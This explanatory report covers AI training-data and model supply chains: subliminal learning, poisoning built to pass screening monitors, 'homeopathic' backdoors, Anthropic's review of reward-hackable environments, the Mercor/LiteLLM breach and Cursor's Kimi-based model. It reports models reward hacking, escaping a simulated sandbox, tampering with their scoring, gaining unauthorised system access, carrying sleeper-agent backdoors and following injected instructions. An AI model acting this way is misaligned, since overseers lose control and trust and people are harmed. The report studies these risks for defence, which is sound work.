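In the original work, the trait passed only between a teacher and student that had started from the same base model. Cloud's team gave a mathematical explanation for this. Training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs adjusts its weights, and if both models started with the same weights, the adjustment tends to make the student more like the teacher in other respects too. This need not happen if their starting weights differ.

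Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when an OLMo model and a Qwen model, from separate families, were each trained on the other's number sequences, none of the three animal preferences tested passed in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a very small model whose several versions let them vary the starting weights and the order of the training data separately.

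Tang and colleagues counted the students whose preference ended up stronger than that of every comparison student trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this test, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% met it, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. A less sensitive test could easily miss effects as small as 0.8 points, so the studies may not really disagree.

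Tang and colleagues also tried training in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. This gives the student much more information than finished text does. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and across several small models a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. So a developer that trains one of its models on another's probabilities should not assume that using different base models will prevent such transfer. A purchased file of finished text doesn't normally include these probabilities.

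A developer that buys text needs to know which model wrote it and which base model that model came from. The risk of transfer is higher if the developer's own model has the same base. Reading the text does not reliably reveal its source, so this information has to come from the vendor's records. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the model that wrote the data may work where inspecting the data does not.

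Testing the teacher also has limits. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass on quite different amounts of the preference, depending on how it had been written into the teacher's own training documents. A developer would therefore want records of those documents too, as a drug maker wants to know who supplied its supplier.

Developers may eventually have a technical test as well. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing the changes that several datasets from one teacher make to a student's weights. The method assumes that the changes specific to each task differ and cancel out on average, while a hidden trait changes the weights in much the same way every time. To use it on purchased data, a developer would first have to know which datasets came from the same teacher. The assumption would also fail for a trait that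 affected only some of the teacher's output.

### Data written to pass a screen

Subliminal learning can happen without anyone intending it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate attempt to get harmful data past a screen. Researchers at Anthropic had a Claude model produce fine-tuning examples meant to make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

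The result shows that passing the monitor is weak evidence that data is safe when an attacker can keep trying, much as passing heparin's published tests was weak evidence of purity when someone had designed the adulterant. It doesn't show how often such data would get into a commercial model. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, who would not usually have unlimited access to a buyer's screening. The target was also a small model, and Anthropic has other defences besides the monitor.

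A vendor can gradually learn how a buyer screens data from which batches the buyer rejects and the reasons it gives. An honest vendor needs those reasons to improve its work, so the buyer can't just withhold them. The buyer can instead keep one screen private and never report its results, or change its screens from time to time. Provenance records, which state who wrote the data and for what purpose, also help because they don't depend on how innocent the text looks. But the vendor can falsify these records, so the buyer needs a way to check them.

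### Poison that needs clean data

A cautious buyer might read the data and also train a small trial model on it to test how the model behaves, much as a drug maker tries a supplier's samples in its own process. This test should catch some data that looks harmless but is not. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the test would fail, because the poison had little effect until the researchers added clean data.

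In one experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. No list contained any German. A student model trained only on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same teacher model had written without the instruction for prompts with other names or no name. The student then gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A student trained only on the first 5,000 lists, for the same number of steps as with the combined lists, still never answered in German.

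The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In a simple network that reads handwritten digits, clean examples raised the success rate of a backdoor from 10% to 61%. In a test closer to AI developers' concerns, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks when instructed to. Training on these examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, asked with the same instruction, from 4.3% to 6.7%. Replacing most of the poisoned examples with clean ones raised the share to 15.7%.

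Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training cannot separate their effects. It tends to link the trait to the task, which is more prominent. The student then doesn't show the trait in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the trigger.

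The share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives about 76%, near the 72% in the experiment. If the added data is unrelated (q = 0), the result stays at 3%.

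The formula is a sketch of the mechanism and doesn't cover everything the researchers saw. One model learned the trait from poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them. Apart from the digit reader, the experiments fine-tuned two small language models, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in large models.

Even so, the result undermines the case for approving data one batch at a time. The danger came from a combination, as it did at Huahai, where the solvent and the nitrite each had a legitimate use. A developer would have to repeat its tests on the mixture it trains on, and again whenever that mixture changes. Records of each batch's source would help it remove one source at a time to see whether the behaviour disappears.

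Provenance can also cause trouble if it is visible in the data. The trigger has to appear in the poisoned examples but not in the clean ones, and a vendor's template or a tag naming the model that wrote the text could meet that condition by accident. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this. A developer that does this should record each example's origin in a separate file that the model won't train on.

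### Anthropic's review of its training environments

Training environments are harder to inspect than text, because the fault may lie in the scoring. Models sometimes find a way to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An environment rewards cheating if it allows this or if its task is impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's inspection of its environments fell behind.

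In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on the model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from training environments that did mention one. Anthropic already automatically reviewed every environment before and during training, but people had to judge whatever the review flagged, and by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

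In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It wrote a specification that every environment and its scoring must now meet, rebuilt the review process, and asked each environment's owners to test and repair it. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could return to training.

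A drug inspector would recognise most of these steps, and would also recognise one of the failures, in which human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and so left flawed environments in training longer than they should have. Huahai's chemists made a similar mistake when they took an unfamiliar peak for noise. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, and it acknowledges that it does not detect some flawed environments.

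To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its real environments that it knew a model could cheat. It then tested the model in simulations, some based on recent security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test area and attack other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly.

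That comparison is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much harm a smaller share of them would do in a normal mixture, because Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their faults. The company suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to incidents in July 2026, when its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, but presents this as a hypothesis.

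Anthropic does not say in its account whether it bought any of the flagged environments, or any of the 80. It refers to environments it was "producing" and to their "owners", which suggests that it built many of them itself, but an employee can also be the "owner" of a purchased one. The difference matters for repairs because Anthropic could order its own staff to stop other work and fix what they had built. To fix a purchased environment, it would need either the full code and someone who understood it, or a contract that obliged the vendor to fix it.

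## Mercor, LiteLLM and the Delve certificates

A data vendor can deliver good data and still harm its customers, because it also holds information about their projects. In March 2026 attackers breached Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to write and grade training data. Its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The compromise began with Trivy, a free security scanner, then spread to LiteLLM, a free software library whose developers used Trivy, and from there to Mercor, which used LiteLLM.

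### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy, a tool maintained by Aqua Security, searches software for known weaknesses. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), a series of updates, describes how attackers compromised it. In late February, they exploited a wrong setting in Trivy's automated release system and took an access token, which works much like a password. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials (passwords and keys), but it missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also tampered with a companion tool that runs Trivy inside other projects' automated builds, redirecting 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code. Aqua removed the malicious files about three hours later, but the attackers published two more on 22 March.

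The altered companion tool first collected credentials from the machine it ran on and sent them to the attackers. It then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The attackers had copied the author, date and description of each original code change. A user with a reason to look closely could have noticed that changes dated years earlier came after one from March 2026.

LiteLLM connects applications to AI services. Its developers ran the scanner Trivy as part of their release process. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three faults in that process. Every step shared one computing environment, that environment held long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, and the developers had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so the process could fetch a new one. Dholakia and Jaff believe that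 a compromised Trivy ran during a scan and gave the attackers the keys.

The attackers then uploaded two malicious releases to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, without going through LiteLLM's release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, whose engineer had caught the malware. Both versions stole credentials, but 1.82.7 did so only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, while 1.82.8 did so whenever Python started, even during installation.

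Aqua had published guidance for users on 20 March, and by 22 March it was advising them to treat every credential the malicious Trivy could reach as stolen. If LiteLLM's developers had pinned a safe version of Trivy and replaced their publishing keys in the next two days, the keys the attackers held would probably have been useless. But the maintainer of a free tool often doesn't know who its users are, so it can't warn them directly.

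### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the bad releases were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and many later accounts repeat this figure. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, with the quarantine at 11:25. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes.

PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. The engineer's log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* shows that a fresh download of version 1.82.8 from PyPI contained the malware at 11:58, half an hour after the supposed quarantine. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. An upload time of 10:39 would put that report at 11:58 too, and the quarantine at about 13:11.

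The download counts also suggest that the bad versions were available for longer than 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions, which would come to only about 68,000 in 40 minutes. The number of victims is much less certain, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. In August, a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), reported that the attack had reached over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.

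The attack spread quickly because many users accepted new versions automatically. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Many people also installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because other packages depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a bad version.

A mistake by the attackers led to the discovery. The malware in version 1.82.8 kept restarting itself, and the engineer's laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running. Claude Code, the AI coding assistant used in the investigation, first misdiagnosed the problem as a runaway session of its own rather than malware, but found the malicious file about half an hour later. If the malware had been better written, the releases could have stayed available much longer.

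### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

Mercor confirmed a security incident on 1 April and described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. On 25 June, after an outside forensic investigation, Mercor (2026) gave a fuller account, stating that the attack had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. It said the impact on customer information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It did not publish the number of people affected or say which customers' information the attackers had reached.

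Others claimed much more. Lapsus$, an extortion group, said it had Mercor's data and posted a sample that included Slack messages and support tickets. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* noted it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the sample, since investigators had linked the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP. According to the law firm Hausfeld's page *Mercor Data Breach*, a lawsuit cites press reports of about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. Mercor gave no volumes in its June account.

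The two versions conflict less than they seem to. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported a class action covering more than 40,000 people. That would be under 1% of Mercor's experts, so "a very limited subset" could accurately describe tens of thousands of people.

For AI developers, the more important question is whether the attackers learned how the developers train their models. A competitor could copy a developer's instructions to experts and its grading criteria, which show which abilities the developer is working on and what it counts as a good answer. Fortune (2026) said in April that reports of the breach exposing customers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed. Mercor later gave each customer the findings specific to that customer, so the customers probably know much more about this than the public does.

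### How Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said the incident did not affect its users' data. Anthropic had not commented when GRC Report published *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating.

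Meta's pause appears to have become permanent. After Mercor published its June account, Meta said it had ended the relationship as part of its security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Meta had not returned by late July. Its departure is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. OpenAI and Anthropic were still among Mercor's main customers in July.

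The three companies may have decided differently because their exposure differed. A customer that ran the work on its own platform had less at risk than one whose project files were on Mercor's systems. None of the three has published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta was too strict or the others too lenient.

### What a sound SOC 2 report covers

LiteLLM had security certifications at the time. The SOC 2 report is a common form of assurance for software companies. An accountant checks the company's controls against criteria from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing.

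A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests samples, and may, for example, pick 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the company closed their accounts on time. The report contains the company's description of its system, the auditor's opinion, and a list of the controls with the result of each test, including failures.

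A sound report of this kind might not have prevented the LiteLLM attack. The company decides which services the report covers, and a software company usually chooses the service its customers pay for. The attackers compromised LiteLLM's free package on PyPI. The attack did not affect the hosted service or the official ready-to-run image, which used pinned versions. An accurate report on the hosted service could have left the free package out.

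The criteria are also broad. They require a company to control who has access to its systems and how it changes its software, but let the company design the controls itself. An auditor would probably have counted a security scan before each release in LiteLLM's favour, but the attackers got in through the scanner. A thorough auditor might still have objected to long-lived publishing keys in an environment shared by every step of the release process. Short-lived keys would have made the attack harder.

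The report would have been even less useful to Meta or OpenAI, which were buying from Mercor. If they had asked for a SOC 2 report on Mercor, it would normally have listed the outside services Mercor depended on, such as cloud hosting, but not every free library it used.

### The accusations against Delve

LiteLLM had obtained its certifications through Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for security audits. An anonymous author accused Delve of producing near-identical audit reports in advance, after an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. Delve denied the accusation. LiteLLM has since changed provider.

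Similar wording is weak evidence by itself. Auditors use standard language for their opinions, and small software companies that prepare with the same product tend to have similar controls. Identical test results at companies with different systems would be much more serious, as would an auditor's conclusions written before the company supplied any evidence. A collection of 494 reports is well suited to finding such patterns, because each buyer normally sees only the few reports that its own suppliers send. But the author's anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to judge how complete the collection was and where it came from.

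If the accusation is true, anyone who relied on those reports was in much the same position as the Panamanian laboratory with its 99.5% glycerin certificate. But that would not make Delve the cause of the breach, because the attackers used stolen keys, and a company with an honest report could have stored its keys the same way.

A buyer can check some of this without special expertise. It should ask for the full report, as European drug makers must, rather than accept a badge on a website. It can look up the accounting firm's licence and ask who chose and paid the firm. The descriptions of tests should refer to systems the supplier uses. A buyer with several suppliers that prepared through the same company can compare their reports, which is roughly what Delve's accuser did on a larger scale.

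### Mercor's customers and its experts

Vendors such as Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell the judgement of subject experts, who work as contractors. A lawyer, for example, may write a difficult question with a model answer, or grade an AI model's attempts against a list of criteria. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of a report by the technology news site The Information.

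About 91% of that revenue came from AI model developers, and losing a few of them would ruin Mercor. That should make an audit hard to refuse, but a single customer's departure may not be much of a threat while demand is this strong. Mercor kept growing after it lost Meta. Its annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier.

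Mercor is also expanding into other components. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments that imitate business software. Dina (2026) noted in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor's chief executive had backed the start-up. A developer that had bought data from Mercor and environments from Deeptune, perhaps to spread its risk, now has one supplier for both.

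Customers who pay for human work can't always be sure they get it. In September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) described contractors who were reportedly removed from ChatGPT-related projects for using AI to complete their evaluation tasks. The projects' rules banned ChatGPT, the writing tool Grammarly and AI detectors. AI-written work is a problem of provenance as well as quality, because text written by a model can carry that model's hidden traits. A vendor that records "written by a human" may only be repeating the contractor's claim.

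### The dispute over Chinese clients

In late 2026 the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese clients, but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue and denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian report based on Forbes.

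Mercor accounts for a small part of American data-labelling firms' sales to Chinese AI developers. The six largest of those developers spend about $500 million a year with such firms, according to Forbes figures in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. One per cent of Mercor's annualised revenue in June would be about $20 million, or 4% of that sum. Mercor's share may grow, since it plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking more clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

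The critics compete with Mercor, so they have an interest in alarming its American customers. But the chief executive's answer is about how much Mercor sells, and those customers would care more about what it sells. A small contract in which Mercor reused another developer's instructions or grading criteria could do more damage than a large one it started from scratch. With access to both customers' files, an independent auditor bound to secrecy could compare the materials from two projects and report only whether they overlapped, so that neither customer saw the other's files. It would be harder to control what experts remember when they move from one client's project to another's.

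### What a customer could have audited

Before the breach, a customer with a right to audit Mercor could have asked for a list of the software it used, including free libraries, and checked whether Mercor had pinned the versions, which is quick to do because pins are recorded in configuration files. The auditor could then have asked which credentials a newly installed package could access, and what an attacker could reach with them. Since the breach, Mercor has audited all its third-party dependencies, begun replacing its keys regularly and tightened its network controls, all of which an auditor might have asked for a year earlier.

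Customers could also have limited what could be stolen by keeping the work on their own platforms. Mercor says the customers that did this were largely protected. Such customers depend less on the vendor's security and can check their own systems without anyone's permission. The vendor's experts still see the tasks, so some information remains exposed.

Auditing Mercor's own suppliers would have been harder. A competent visitor could have found all three faults in LiteLLM's release process, but people who download a free library usually have no contract with its developers, and so no right to visit. An AI system also has far more software packages than a medicine has starting materials. An AI developer could reasonably require Mercor to examine the few packages that handle its credentials or customer data, but not to audit thousands of volunteers.

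For the rest, automatic rules are more practical than visits. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", in which the installer refuses any package published in, say, the last three days. This is like a drug maker's quarantine for new deliveries, and it would have kept out both bad versions of LiteLLM, which were available for less than three hours. Aqua's experience supports the idea. Its commercial product uses a copy of Trivy that lags behind the free one and gets a security review before each update, and the malicious version never reached it.

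A cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them, and it works only if someone else finds the malware during the wait. It also might not have stopped the attack on Trivy's companion tool, because the attackers moved old version labels to new code. Users have to pin the exact code by its hash, not just its version number, to guard against that.

A program can also automatically compare a package with its public source code. Neither bad version of LiteLLM had a matching release in the project's code repository, so this check could have rejected both before installation. FutureSearch argues that the attack would have failed if LiteLLM had used PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system that accepts uploads only from an approved release process and uses short-lived keys. It probably would have stopped the attackers from uploading with the keys they stole. But they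 already had malicious code running inside LiteLLM's build environment, so they might have tried to take over the release process itself.

After a breach, a customer also has to consider whether anyone altered the data it bought. Mercor described exposed information and did not mention altered data. But even a small amount of poisoned data can do harm, so a customer would want evidence that its data was intact. If it had kept a hash of every file it received before the attack, it could confirm that its stored copies had not changed. To check files delivered later, it would need Mercor's access logs or the experts' original work.

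Those records may not be available for long. In November 2026 Sama, a data-labelling firm that had worked for Meta and OpenAI, was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). If a vendor holds the only record of who wrote a developer's data, the developer could lose that record when the vendor closes. The developer should ask for a copy with each delivery, and its contract should cover what happens to its files if the vendor closes.

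## Cursor's model built on Kimi K2.5, and how a base model can be tested

In March 2026, Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the popular AI coding tool Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Its base model was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, but Cursor's launch announcement did not mention this. Unlike Mercor's customers, who knew their supplier, programmers who paid for Composer 2 did not know whose model it was built on.

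### How the origin became public

Soon after Composer 2 launched, an X user posting as Fynn claimed that it was "just Kimi 2.5" with additional reinforcement learning. According to poweredbyai.app's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot* (2026), the evidence was code that seemed to identify the model as Kimi, and Fynn mocked Cursor for not renaming the model ID. Such a label is weak evidence because a developer can give a model any name. If Cursor had changed the label, its customers might never have found out that the model was built on Kimi.

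Both companies then confirmed the claim. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation (quoted in Willison, 2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, acknowledged that leaving Kimi out had been "a miss", according to *Cursor’s new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5*. Later that month, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named the base model.

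The researchers say they compared candidate base models on how well each predicted Cursor's own code, its knowledge of programming, and how well it kept track of changing information. They also considered how efficiently each model would run. These criteria are sensible for a coding product, but they cover only ability and efficiency. Choosing a drug's active ingredient this way would mean testing whether it worked without asking who made it or how.

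Cursor then continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code, and followed this with reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that closely imitated real Cursor sessions. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would leave out the reinforcement learning. Robinson's post referred to computing, so eWEEK's version is probably right. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had.

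In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi model. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the training compute at 85%. If Cursor calculated this figure the same way as the earlier one, its own training compute grew from 3 times Moonshot's to about 5.7 times.

These shares do not measure how much of the base model's behaviour remains. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts, and was most persistent in the largest models. Nobody has published evidence that Kimi contained such a backdoor. If it did, Cursor's further training might have weakened it, because that training was much heavier than the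 training in Anthropic's experiment and had a different purpose.

### What the licence required

Kimi K2.5 comes with the MIT licence, which is standard and very permissive, plus one added condition. A company must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in its product if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. A forum discussion of the release, *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, quotes the clause, which explicitly covers derivative works.

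Press reports at the time put Cursor's annualised revenue above $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. Its interface showed the name Composer 2. Under the public licence alone, Cursor would therefore seem to have been in breach.

But Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting firm Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. A copyright owner can grant different terms to different customers, so a private agreement may have removed the display condition. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the contract. A breach looks unlikely, though, because Moonshot has the right to complain and instead endorsed the arrangement publicly.

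The condition would have acted as a crude label, since users would have seen what they were running. But Moonshot wrote it to get credit and could waive it without asking Cursor's customers. A customer who wants to know the base model needs its own contract with the seller to require disclosure, and notice before the base changes.

### The House committees' investigation

In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They first wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results on 20 November.

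Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). One handled about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made real use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running each one. Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but gave no timetable.

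Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them. Use of such models is hard to count because free downloads produce no invoices. The committees noted that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for millions of customers.

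The chairmen compared the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Composer 2 fits the comparison better because Cursor would have to repeat much of its own training if it changed the base model.

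The committees' security evidence is also mixed. In April Moolenaar warned that Chinese companies could hand over data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). By November the committees accepted that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They also cited a test that stripped the safeguards from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu for an estimated $4,400, reducing its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is a good reason to worry about what criminals will do with the model, but it isn't much evidence of risk to a company that uses it for customer support.

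The committees also found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects, which is more relevant to buyers. CrowdStrike, a security company, had published a similar result in November 2025. In its tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious weaknesses in 19% of ordinary cases, and in 27% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. The effect on a buyer is similar either way, and CrowdStrike needed only to run the model on many prompts to find it.

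The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- build an American open-weight alternative,
- set a standard for recording where models come from,
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product,
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure,
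- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

Cursor's customers could have learned from a bill of materials what they learned from Fynn, if Cursor had filled it in honestly. The ban is cruder. It protects buyers against faults that testing would miss, but only if they can recognise a Chinese model after someone has adapted and renamed it. It also doesn't protect them from careless American suppliers.

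### Why companies use these models anyway

Cost is the simplest reason. Composer 2 launched at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. On Cursor's own benchmark it scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. A company's own benchmark tends to favour its product, but at a tenth of the price, Composer 2 would still be attractive if its true score were somewhat lower. The committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, and the best American one ranked tenth in the list they consulted.

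Buyers can also customise an open-weight model in ways that a closed model's owner may not allow. Cursor could not have continued pretraining Claude or GPT-5.4. It also competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, so it had a commercial reason to want its own model.

Open weights also make it easier to keep control of a component after approving it. A company that stores its own copy and records the hash can confirm that it is running the version it tested, while the maker of a closed model can replace it at any time. In this respect, a downloaded Chinese model is easier to qualify than an American one that a buyer can only access over the internet. The advantage shrinks if the buyer needs another company to host the model. Few companies have the hardware to run a model as large as Moonshot's later Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

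A stored copy also does not guarantee access to new versions. The chairmen wrote that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

### An identity test for weights

A buyer who has both models' weights can test whether one model descends from the other. A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers usually survive later training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a statistical test on this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The test compares the similarity of two models' weights or internal activity with the similarity expected if the models had started from separate random numbers.

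The researchers applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including some in which one model had gone through extensive further training. The test resembles a drug maker's specific identity test, and likewise doesn't show whether the material is pure. It could expose a supplier that sold a renamed Qwen model as its own. Cursor could have used it to check a downloaded model's claimed ancestry, but its customers could not have used it on Composer 2, because they never received the weights.

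### Government evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests Chinese models. It can test open-weight models without their makers' permission.

In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and concluded that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the test of most interest to buyers, the evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, had to read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running the American models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on login details in the simulation. When the evaluators used a common method to get round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly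 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

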